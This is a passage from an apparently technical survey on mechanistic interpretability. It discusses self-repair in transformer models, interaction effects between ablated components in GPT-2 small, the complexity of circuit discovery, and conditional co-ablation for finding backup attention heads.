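Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's overall size (the LayerNorm scale). Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the new value $S'$ is lower and the division enlarges everything that is left. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

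$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it. Only the normalisation comes after the last layer's heads in this model, so no backup could have caused these results.

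Across many layers and models, repair by normalisation averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, and they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100% to get a usable average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale fixed while ablating.

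#### Erasing neurons and backup heads

Rushing and Nanda also traced reduced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated a head just before the end of the model and looked at the last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, the top repairing neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Often this neuron had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation. These neurons changed from prompt to prompt, so a list of them wouldn't be very useful. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out.

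The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are still the clearest case of preemption, but Rushing and Nanda found that on more general text they sometimes move names in the intact model too. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream as the earlier name movers read it, the backups also started moving names. This fits an account in which the stream contains a signal that a name is needed, the first head that can move the name does so, and its output turns the signal off. Removing that head would leave the signal on for a later head.

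Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair would be unsurprising if each layer refines the current guess at the next word. They present this idea as speculative and give evidence against it. In their experience, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, and some circuits are too complex for a later head to repeat.

### Layers that partly undo the previous layer

More recent work suggests that erasure isn't confined to a few late components. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the residual stream, which is negative when the two additions oppose each other. If layers only added new information, the values should be around zero or above. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the typical value for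 neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some. This happened without any ablation. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way.

To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more strongly, and weakening it reduced the opposition roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer began to write in a direction similar to the missing one, most strongly in the early layers. That looks like self-repair, though they warn that such an extreme change may trigger something unrelated to the normal correction.

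They also estimated how the second layer responds to small changes along different directions. For many of the main directions in the first layer's output, the response was close to −1, which means the second layer removes what the first adds. Along these directions, the first layer could have a large direct effect on the output but a total effect of nearly zero, even with no backup anywhere in the model.

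GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so its balance between backups and erasure may not hold for newer models. This matters because much of the evidence on ablation comes from GPT-2 small. The difference isn't clear-cut, though, because Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small has erasing neurons too.

### Heads that matter only as a group

Ablating a group of components can have a large effect even when ablating each one alone seems to have none. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied models that take both images and text. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the pictured object was or what colour it usually is. They used only examples where the intact model answered both questions correctly, and found a set of attention heads that carried information about which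 colour to report. They then set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token while asking about the usual colour, and counted how often the answer changed from the usual colour to the pictured one.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers that changed when the whole group was ablated | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Of those, share that no single head could change | 85.5% | 35.3% |
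| Answers that changed with the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |

Ablating the same groups changed only 2.4% and 0.8% of the answers about the colour in the picture, so the ablations hadn't simply broken the models.

The 85.5% is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because Lietzow and colleagues also found that single ablations lowered the logit margin between the two colours by 0.2 to 1.7. Even 21 drops of 0.2 would add up to 4.2 logits, which could easily be enough to change an answer. We would expect this pattern from many additive contributions, like the supporters in the 17–2 vote. Lietzow and colleagues describe the heads' contributions as partial and individually insufficient, although they also call the answers that no single head could change "compensated". Evidence of compensation would be a joint drop in the margin larger than the sum of the separate drops,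 or a head that changed its output when another was removed.

The three arrangements are harder to tell apart in an experiment on GPT-2 small. Wang mapped the connections between heads using only the model's weights and identified a community of 30 heads that included all five known induction heads. Wang measured how well the model copied a repeated block of random tokens by how much its loss fell the second time the block appeared. Fixing all 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of this fall, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups matched for size and spread across layers. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

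Removing any one of the other 25 heads has little effect, and Wang concludes that they contain redundant machinery. They must do more than supply the five induction heads, since removing those five would already have cut that route. But the missing 34 points divided among 25 heads is only about 1.4 points each, so the result could come from small additive contributions, or from backups that become active when the induction heads are removed. Recording the 25 heads' outputs with and without the five induction heads would help distinguish these explanations.

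### Is it acceptable to miss some components?

One objection Mueller considers to worrying about missed components is that a search over so many will always miss some, and that this is acceptable if it makes the search possible. Mueller replies that the omissions may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will systematically hide those kinds, and the resulting picture of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

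Rushing and Nanda's observations give this reply some support. If models repair the loss of name movers but not of induction heads, single ablations will be better at finding induction heads than name movers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, single ablations would be more likely to miss the more important components.

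Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, however, because it only requires deciding whether a component is important, not measuring its exact effect. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, even a large proportional reduction in their measured effects will often leave them above the cutoff. Rushing and Nanda expect mistakes mainly among borderline components, and on narrow sets of prompts where repair may be complete. Their argument seems right for primary components with incomplete backups, but it doesn't cover the backups themselves, whose effect in the intact model may be close to zero.

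The other objection is that these puzzles assume an effect either happens or doesn't, whereas a network's outputs are continuous, so a partly redundant component will still have some measurable effect. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but points again to cutoffs, which treat a small effect as none. In the vision-language experiment, for example, the margins showed that single heads mattered, but most of their effect was missing from the count of changed answers.

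The objection is still strong against simultaneous causes in particular. Mueller conceded that, as of 2024, nobody had shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. There were examples of preemption and good evidence of redundancy in general, but several causes of the same effect would often add up, so each could still be detected.

Neither of the 2026 group ablations is conclusive, because additive contributions could explain both results. The closest evidence is the OR gates that Chen and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. They patched individual connections, which makes a dormant backup a less likely explanation. But GPT-2 small isn't a large model, and a connection that only denoising detects may be only partly redundant, with a noising effect just below the cutoff.

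## Interaction effects between components

Testing components one at a time gives misleading results when other components compensate for a loss, or when a component acts only through others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe both problems with a single quantity, the *interaction effect* (INT), which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

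### One quantity from four runs

A researcher can give the model the clean input $a$ or the corrupted input $a'$, and separately give component $M$ its clean or corrupted activation. This makes four runs:

| | $M$ clean | $M$ corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Corrupted input | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ |

The noising effect (NIE) is the difference across the top row, and the denoising effect (PIE) is the difference across the bottom row. INT is the first difference minus the second:

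$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

It follows that

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

If corrupting $M$ makes the same difference whatever the rest of the model is doing, INT is zero and the two tests agree. These are the values for one input to each of the gates introduced earlier, plus the partly redundant gate:

| Gate | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ | PIE | INT | NIE |
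|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER (average) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1,\,0.7x_1+0.7x_2)$ | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

Heimersheim and Nanda explained the first two rows in words, and Chen and colleagues sorted connections into the three pure types. INT adds a scale between these types, which suits real components better.

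The same four runs also account for the whole difference between the clean and corrupted scores:

$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of the clean input through everything except $M$, or $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$. In the OR gate, the decomposition gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, because either input alone can produce the output and INT subtracts the overlap. In the AND gate, it gives $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$, because neither input has any effect without the other.

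### Why the rest of the model matters

A transformer component adds its output to a residual stream that carries everything else past it. When a researcher patches one head, the rest of the stream still holds information from the prompt the model is running on, so later layers receive the patched output together with that information.

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream at that layer into the final score. With $z'$ for the stream on the corrupted prompt,

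$$\text{INT} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) + \Psi(z').$$

If $\Psi$ is a weighted sum plus a constant, everything cancels and INT is zero. Otherwise, for small changes,

$$\text{INT} \approx \delta_M^{\top} H\, \delta_B$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. Later layers do curve. Attention multiplies one quantity computed from the stream by another, and normalisation divides by the stream's overall size.

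INT multiplies the two changes together, so it grows faster than they do. Take $\Psi(z) = z + 0.1z^2$, starting from $z' = 0$. If both changes are 1, PIE is 1.1 and INT is 0.2. If both are 3, PIE is 3.9, a little more than triple, and INT is 1.8, nine times as large. This is why noising and denoising agree more closely when the corrupted prompt differs in only one respect.

The approximation uses the curvature at one point, so it can fail for large changes. At the corrupted end of the OR gate, where both inputs are 0, the function is linear and $H$ is zero. INT is still −1, because the output reaches its cap somewhere between the two prompts. GPT-2's functions are smooth, but they can curve sharply some distance from the starting point. It is safer to say that INT is negligible when the model is nearly linear over the whole range between the clean and corrupted activations.

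INT is also zero when $\delta_M$ is zero. This is the case for the perfectly dormant backup described earlier, which is off on both prompts, so all the changes in the formula come from the bypass. INT is zero too for component $A$ in the example $y = B - A$ with $B = A$, because none of the four runs changes the output. INT covers both kinds of problem, but a value of zero doesn't rule out either one.

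### Models with and without interaction

The rank correlations between NIE and PIE reported earlier measure how much INT reorders the heads. They ranged from 0.15 to 0.996, depending on the model and the prompts. A correlation can be high despite some interaction if the interaction doesn't change the order of the heads. It can also be high because the corrupted prompt barely changes the relevant heads, for example when swapping names leaves a detector of repeated names in the same state.

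By contrast, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no INT in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr gives researchers test models whose workings they already know. A plausible reason for the low INT is that Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so changes to different variables seldom meet on the way to the output.

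This weakens the case for validating circuit methods on compiled models, where interactions are nearly absent. A method that scores components one at a time can do very well on these models, but that is little evidence that it will work on GPT-2 small. In Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, the compiled circuits passed every test, while the GPT-2 circuits failed all three strict ones. Interactions may partly explain the difference, though the published GPT-2 circuits were also less certain to begin with.

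### Which heads each ranking loses

To see where interaction arises in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the template of its partner and used three unrelated names. These are some of the results, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
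| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

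The induction heads, previous-token heads and most duplicate-token heads have a PIE of almost exactly zero, so they act almost entirely through INT, because their signal is useless without a "Mary" to copy. Head 8.6 is the most extreme case, with the largest noising effect in the model but only the 133rd largest denoising effect.

The name movers show the opposite pattern. For head 9.9, a negative INT cancels nearly nine tenths of the PIE. Copying head 9.6's clean output into a corrupted run shifts the prediction strongly toward "Mary", yet ablating the head in a clean run also raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John", by 0.473. A researcher with only the noising result would class it with the negative name movers. Reduced suppression by head 10.7 may account for part of the increase, but INT can't be used to identify which components respond.

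Suppose a researcher keeps the 26 top-ranked heads, to match the size of the published circuit. Ranking by NIE would recover 19 of the 26 published heads, missing name mover 9.6, four backup name movers and both negative name movers. Ranking by PIE would recover only 14, and the heads it missed would include all the duplicate-token and previous-token heads and three of the four induction heads. Ranking by absolute size would recover the negative name movers, but not a head whose PIE is zero.

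These averages are precise because they are taken over 1,000 pairs, but they are a poor guide to what a head does on any one sentence. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### From one component to a set

INT describes how a component depends on everything else at once. To study particular components together, let $E(C)$ be the drop in the score when a researcher noises every member of a set $C$ in a clean run. For two components, the *cross-interaction* is

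$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\}).$$

xINT equals the amount by which $A$'s effect grows once $B$ is removed. Its signs are the reverse of those for INT. An input to an AND gate has no effect once the other input is removed, so its xINT is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. An input to an OR gate becomes essential once the other is removed, which gives $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. For the dormant backup, whose INT is zero, xINT with the primary is also +1.

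In GPT-2 small's circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These add up to 0.891, but ablating both together lowered the score by 1.107. The cross-interaction is therefore +0.216, which suggests that the two blocks partly compensate for each other. The MLP block in layer 0 had a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three blocks, as we would expect if it supplies their inputs.

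With more than two components there are also interactions among triples, quadruples and so on. Added together, they make up the whole difference between the joint effect and the separate effects:

$$E(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq C \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

Measuring the total interaction effect takes little compute, because it requires only the single ablations and one joint ablation. Dividing that total among subsets of components becomes infeasible, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

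The separate noising effects of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit add up to 5.66. Ablating all 26 together has an effect of 4.75, so the cross-interactions come to −0.91. Ablating all 144 heads together has a smaller effect, 3.68, even though their separate effects add up to 6.20, so the cross-interactions come to −2.52.

The comparison also implies that, once the circuit is removed, removing the other 118 heads raises the logit difference by $4.75 - 3.68 = 1.07$. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ablated edges. When every head is corrupted, nothing in particular favours either name. When only the circuit heads are corrupted, the others still process a sentence in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, and they seem to push the output towards "John".

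### What the sign can and can't show

The cross-interactions of the S-inhibition heads fit the published circuit well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and all 36 values were negative. The largest in magnitude was −0.503, between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. The drop from ablating head 5.5 is normally 1.082, but only about 0.58 when head 8.6 is already ablated, as we would expect if nearly half of head 5.5's effect passes through head 8.6. But two parallel inputs to an AND gate would also give a negative value, so the sign alone doesn't show that one head feeds the other.

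A positive interaction is also ambiguous, because it can occur between heads that are not substitutes. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had positive interactions, the largest being +0.630 between heads 8.6 and 10.7. Ablating head 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.249, but with head 8.6 ablated it raises it by only about 0.62. Head 10.7 suppresses whatever name earlier components favour, so its effect probably shrinks because the name movers favour "Mary" less strongly without head 8.6.

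In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object to single signed scores on more general grounds. Their main example is a function of three random binary inputs that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some pairwise interaction scores are zero for this function, and others are 1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that pairs of inputs interact by themselves.

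They propose three numbers for each component, based on how much it improves the prediction when added to different sets of other components:

- *uniqueness* is its smallest improvement in any setting;
- *redundancy* is its improvement when added alone, minus the smallest;
- *synergy* is its largest improvement, minus the improvement when added alone.

In the three-input example, each input has zero uniqueness, zero redundancy and a synergy of 1/2. When Aghilar and colleagues applied these measures to ten heads in the indirect-object task, name mover 9.6 had negative uniqueness, so it made the prediction worse in at least one setting. This agrees with its negative NIE.

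The objection applies to INT when a head has both kinds of relationship, as head 8.6 does with heads 5.5 and 10.7, because opposite contributions can cancel within one number. The mathematical result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since it concerns cases where every interaction involves three or more components. Aghilar and colleagues say that it isn't a universal impossibility. Their alternative also takes a lot of computation, as ten heads require 1,024 combinations and all 144 would require about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

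### Are the backup heads really backups?

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers, and noted that only four of them behave like name movers. If a head takes over when the name movers fail, ablating it should do more damage once they are gone. The cross-interaction with all three name movers together measures exactly this increase:

| Backup head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers intact | Gain when they are ablated |
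|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.017 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | 0.009 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.097 |
| 10.2 | copies both names | 0.052 | 0.260 |
| 11.9 | copies both names | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | lowers the score of "John" | 0.336 | 0.028 |
| 11.2 | raises the score of "John" | −0.359 | 0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers gain almost nothing. Head 11.2 gains the most, changing from harmful in the intact model to helpful when the name movers are missing.

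INT would not have predicted this. Head 10.10 has the most negative INT of the eight, at −0.368, which suggests it is a backup, but it gains nothing. Head 11.2 has an INT of 0.002. The four runs used to compute INT corrupt either one component or the whole input, so they don't show what happens when only the name movers fail.

Part of the explanation may be how Wang and colleagues assigned the label. They chose heads whose effect after they removed the name movers exceeded 2% of the logit difference, and a head can pass that test even if its effect hasn't grown. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 may be weak name movers that work alongside the main three, which would fit Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads sometimes move names in intact models.

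However, a small gain for one head doesn't show that it never compensates, because the other seven backups are still present and may cover for it. Measurements on the whole group support the original account. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set heads to zero on the same task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their individual effects.

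*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper that builds a search method on interactions, also tested the groups. It found that noising all the backups together caused a drop of 0.74, while noising all the name movers caused a drop of only 0.14. Holding some later components at their clean values as witnesses reversed the order, with drops of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

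The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 small has backup capacity for its name movers. It doesn't show that each of the eight heads is a backup, because a head can resemble a name mover without replacing one. The head that gains most when name movers are ablated doesn't resemble a name mover.

### Dependence on known groups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard interaction as useful evidence. It can show that a component's measured importance depends on the prompt, or that ranking components by their individual effects will miss part of the mechanism. But they could interpret their interaction values only because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by hand, using ablations of several heads together. The values were fairly consistent within most groups, and the groups had distinct functions.

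They warn that other models and tasks may not divide up so neatly. If many components each contribute a little to several functions, their interactions will be mixtures that are hard to interpret. Even for the later-year circuit in the same model, nobody had previously ablated combinations of MLP blocks, so there was no independent result to confirm or contradict the apparent overlap between layers 1 and 2. Fully accounting for interactions would still require a search over combinations, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer INT only as a way to guide that search.

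## Finding redundant components by joint and conditional ablation

Ablating components one at a time can miss redundant ones, so a researcher can ablate them together instead. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra component. A researcher could test all $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ subsets of the 11 name movers and backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but the model's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

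A clever algorithm might not need to check every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how far this hope is justified. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks without attention, and treated each neuron as a component. These are some of their results for a network's answer on a single input:

| Question | Difficulty |
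|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most $k$ neurons that gives the full network's answer by itself? | NP-complete |
| Are there at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the answer? | NP-complete |
| Are there at most $k$ neurons that include a member of every circuit sufficient for the answer? | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a chosen group $H$? | coNP-complete, but feasible if $H$ is small |
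| Which circuit gives the full network's answer and contains at least one known neuron that it can't lose? | efficiently solvable |

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult, and coNP-complete problems are NP-complete problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Under similar assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms that guarantee a nearly optimal answer to the first three questions. Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty.

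The fourth question, about redundancy, becomes manageable when $H$ is small because a researcher can test every subset of $H$, as with the 11 heads above. The researcher must first know which components to put in $H$.

The last question is easy because the requirements are much weaker. A researcher can remove neurons one by one until the network's answer changes. The set that remained just before the change still gives the original answer and needs the neuron whose removal changed it, but its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also removes parts one at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

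These worst-case results show that no efficient method is likely to work on every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this possibility. In practice, researchers avoid the full search by testing only some subsets, and their choice of subsets determines which kinds of redundancy they can find.

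### Combining noising and denoising

The restriction that takes the least compute is to keep testing individual edges, but in both directions. Chen and colleagues' version of ACDC deletes an edge only if the extra damage from corrupting it in the clean run, plus the extra change from restoring it in the corrupted run, is below the threshold. Whichever input to a two-input OR gate is tested first, corrupting it has an effect of 0 and restoring it has an effect of 1, so the edge stays. The other input then gives the same result.

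To sort the edges into gates, they run the two searches separately and compare the resulting circuits:

- An edge that only noising finds is an AND edge.
- An edge that only denoising finds is an OR edge.
- An edge that both find is an ADDER edge.

The AND, OR and ADDER labels were checked on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two edges into the same component. The results matched how the three gates should behave. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing a second ADDER edge added a lot of damage.

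The rule doesn't quite fit ACDC and Edge Pruning, though. With either method, noising keeps only one input to an OR gate, and denoising keeps both. The input that appears in both circuits then counts as an ADDER edge, although it belongs to the OR gate. The rule works better with EAP, which finds neither input when noising and both when denoising.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. Many ADDER edges were labeled AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and OR when it was much larger. They therefore assume that circuits of equal size give the best comparison. But two sets of equal size always have equally many members outside their overlap, so the rule then yields as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model computes.

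The reported proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges in the combined circuits also depend on the search method. ACDC found about equal numbers of each type. EAP found far fewer OR edges than AND or ADDER edges, and Edge Pruning found many ADDER edges but few AND or OR edges. These figures can't establish how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

There is better evidence that the combined search makes circuits more stable. In the earlier comparison of circuits from different random seeds, it reduced the number of differing edges for Edge Pruning by about 90 at 1,000 edges and about 510 at 5,000 edges, roughly a tenth of the circuit's size in both cases. For ACDC the reduction was between 2% and 3.5% of the circuit's size. The combined search helped EAP most. Removing EAP's combined circuits did the most extra damage, and EAP was the only method whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful.

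Using both directions still misses a perfectly dormant backup. To find one, a researcher has to disable another component first.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a set of primary components $S$ that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name movers. Their method, *conditional co-ablation* or CoAx, measures how much each other component's effect grows when $S$ is missing:

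1. Run the intact model and save the logits $z_0$.
2. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and save $z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Ablate all of $S$ together and save $z_S$.
4. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together, for each candidate, and save $z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.

The score is

$$\text{CoAx}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change $v$, with $p_i$ for the intact model's probability of token $i$,

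$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability, averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount counts as no change because it leaves the probabilities the same. The researcher doesn't need to specify the right answer.

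A dormant backup has no effect at step 2 and a large one at step 4, so it gets a high score. An irrelevant component has no effect at either step, so it scores zero. A component that is equally important with and without $S$ also scores zero, because subtracting its two equal effects leaves nothing.

#### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to a whole class of ordinary scores. Their example is a model with the output

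$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the contribution the primary set normally makes to the logits, $q$ is 1 if that set is present and 0 if it isn't, and $a_b$ is the activation of the backup $b$. Another component, $n$, doesn't appear in the formula. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1.

In the intact model, $q=1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. The same is true of $n$, so any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect gives $b$ and $n$ the same value. Once the primary set is ablated, $q=0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes $w$, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

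The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other. Gong and colleagues found one such score, described below, that works well without removing any components.

#### Recovering the backup name movers

They tested CoAx on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. With the three name movers as $S$, they ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight documented backups placed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

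| Score | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* (a gradient method) | intact model | 0.665 |
| Second ablation only (step 4 without the subtraction) | model without name movers | 0.758 |
| CoAx | both | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | intact model, pairs of heads | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. When Gong and colleagues applied the same subtraction to AtP*, its AUC rose to 0.938. Even with an AUC of 0.941, CoAx ranks many heads that aren't backups near the top, because such heads greatly outnumber the backups. Only four of its top eight heads were documented backups, though AtP* had none in its top eight.

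Agreement with these labels is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by ablating the name movers. Some of the labels may also be wrong, for reasons given in the previous section. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating the name movers. It contained five heads that attend to the indirect object and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five were documented backups. CoAx recovered this list with an AUC of 0.983.

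To check that the result depended on removing the right heads, they scored 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage done, size of output change, and depth in the model. With these wrong sets as $S$, the AUC on new prompts averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. This is good evidence that CoAx doesn't simply detect heads that react to any disturbance. The method also relies heavily on the choice of $S$. A single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

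#### Completing the circuit

Next, they added CoAx's top eight heads to an incomplete circuit and tested whether removing the name movers changed the circuit's logit difference by as much as it changed the full model's. The two changes differed by 0.47 for the original circuit, 0.24 with the eight heads added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead.

The gap's fall from 0.47 to 0.24 is weak evidence that these heads are the missing backups. Ranking heads by the second ablation alone gave a smaller gap, 0.18, even though only one of the eight heads selected this way was a documented backup. The test also compares the circuit and the model after one particular removal, whereas completeness, as Wang and colleagues define it, requires them to agree after every removal.

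Another experiment separates the two rankings more clearly. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by 0.90 for CoAx's eight heads and by only 0.03 for those chosen by the second ablation alone. CoAx found heads whose response helps preserve the answer, even though half of them weren't on the list of backups.

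#### Other mechanisms and models

The results beyond this circuit are weaker. Gong and colleagues ran the same kind of freezing test on single heads in GPT-2 small for four primary sets, each with three prompt formats. CoAx scores agreed with the amount of repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten others, chosen either by one of the methods or at random, and compared the damage. CoAx's choices did more damage than random ones in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. But the average for AtP*, which uses only the intact model, was 6.9 times. Induction heads may be a poor test case, since Rushing and Nanda had seen little sign that models compensate for losing them.

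CoAx can also miss backups that can substitute for each other. Suppose a primary component has two backups, and each can replace it completely. With the primary ablated, ablating either backup alone leaves the other working, so both score zero. Backups that only partly replace the primary are easier to find, which may be why the method works on GPT-2 small.

Because $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an effect but not its direction, CoAx can also miss a head that changes from harmful to helpful. In the interaction measurements, removing the name movers changed head 11.2's effect on the logit difference from −0.36 to +0.24. A score based on size would fall, even though this head's effect increased the most.

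### Sampling sets and pinning witnesses

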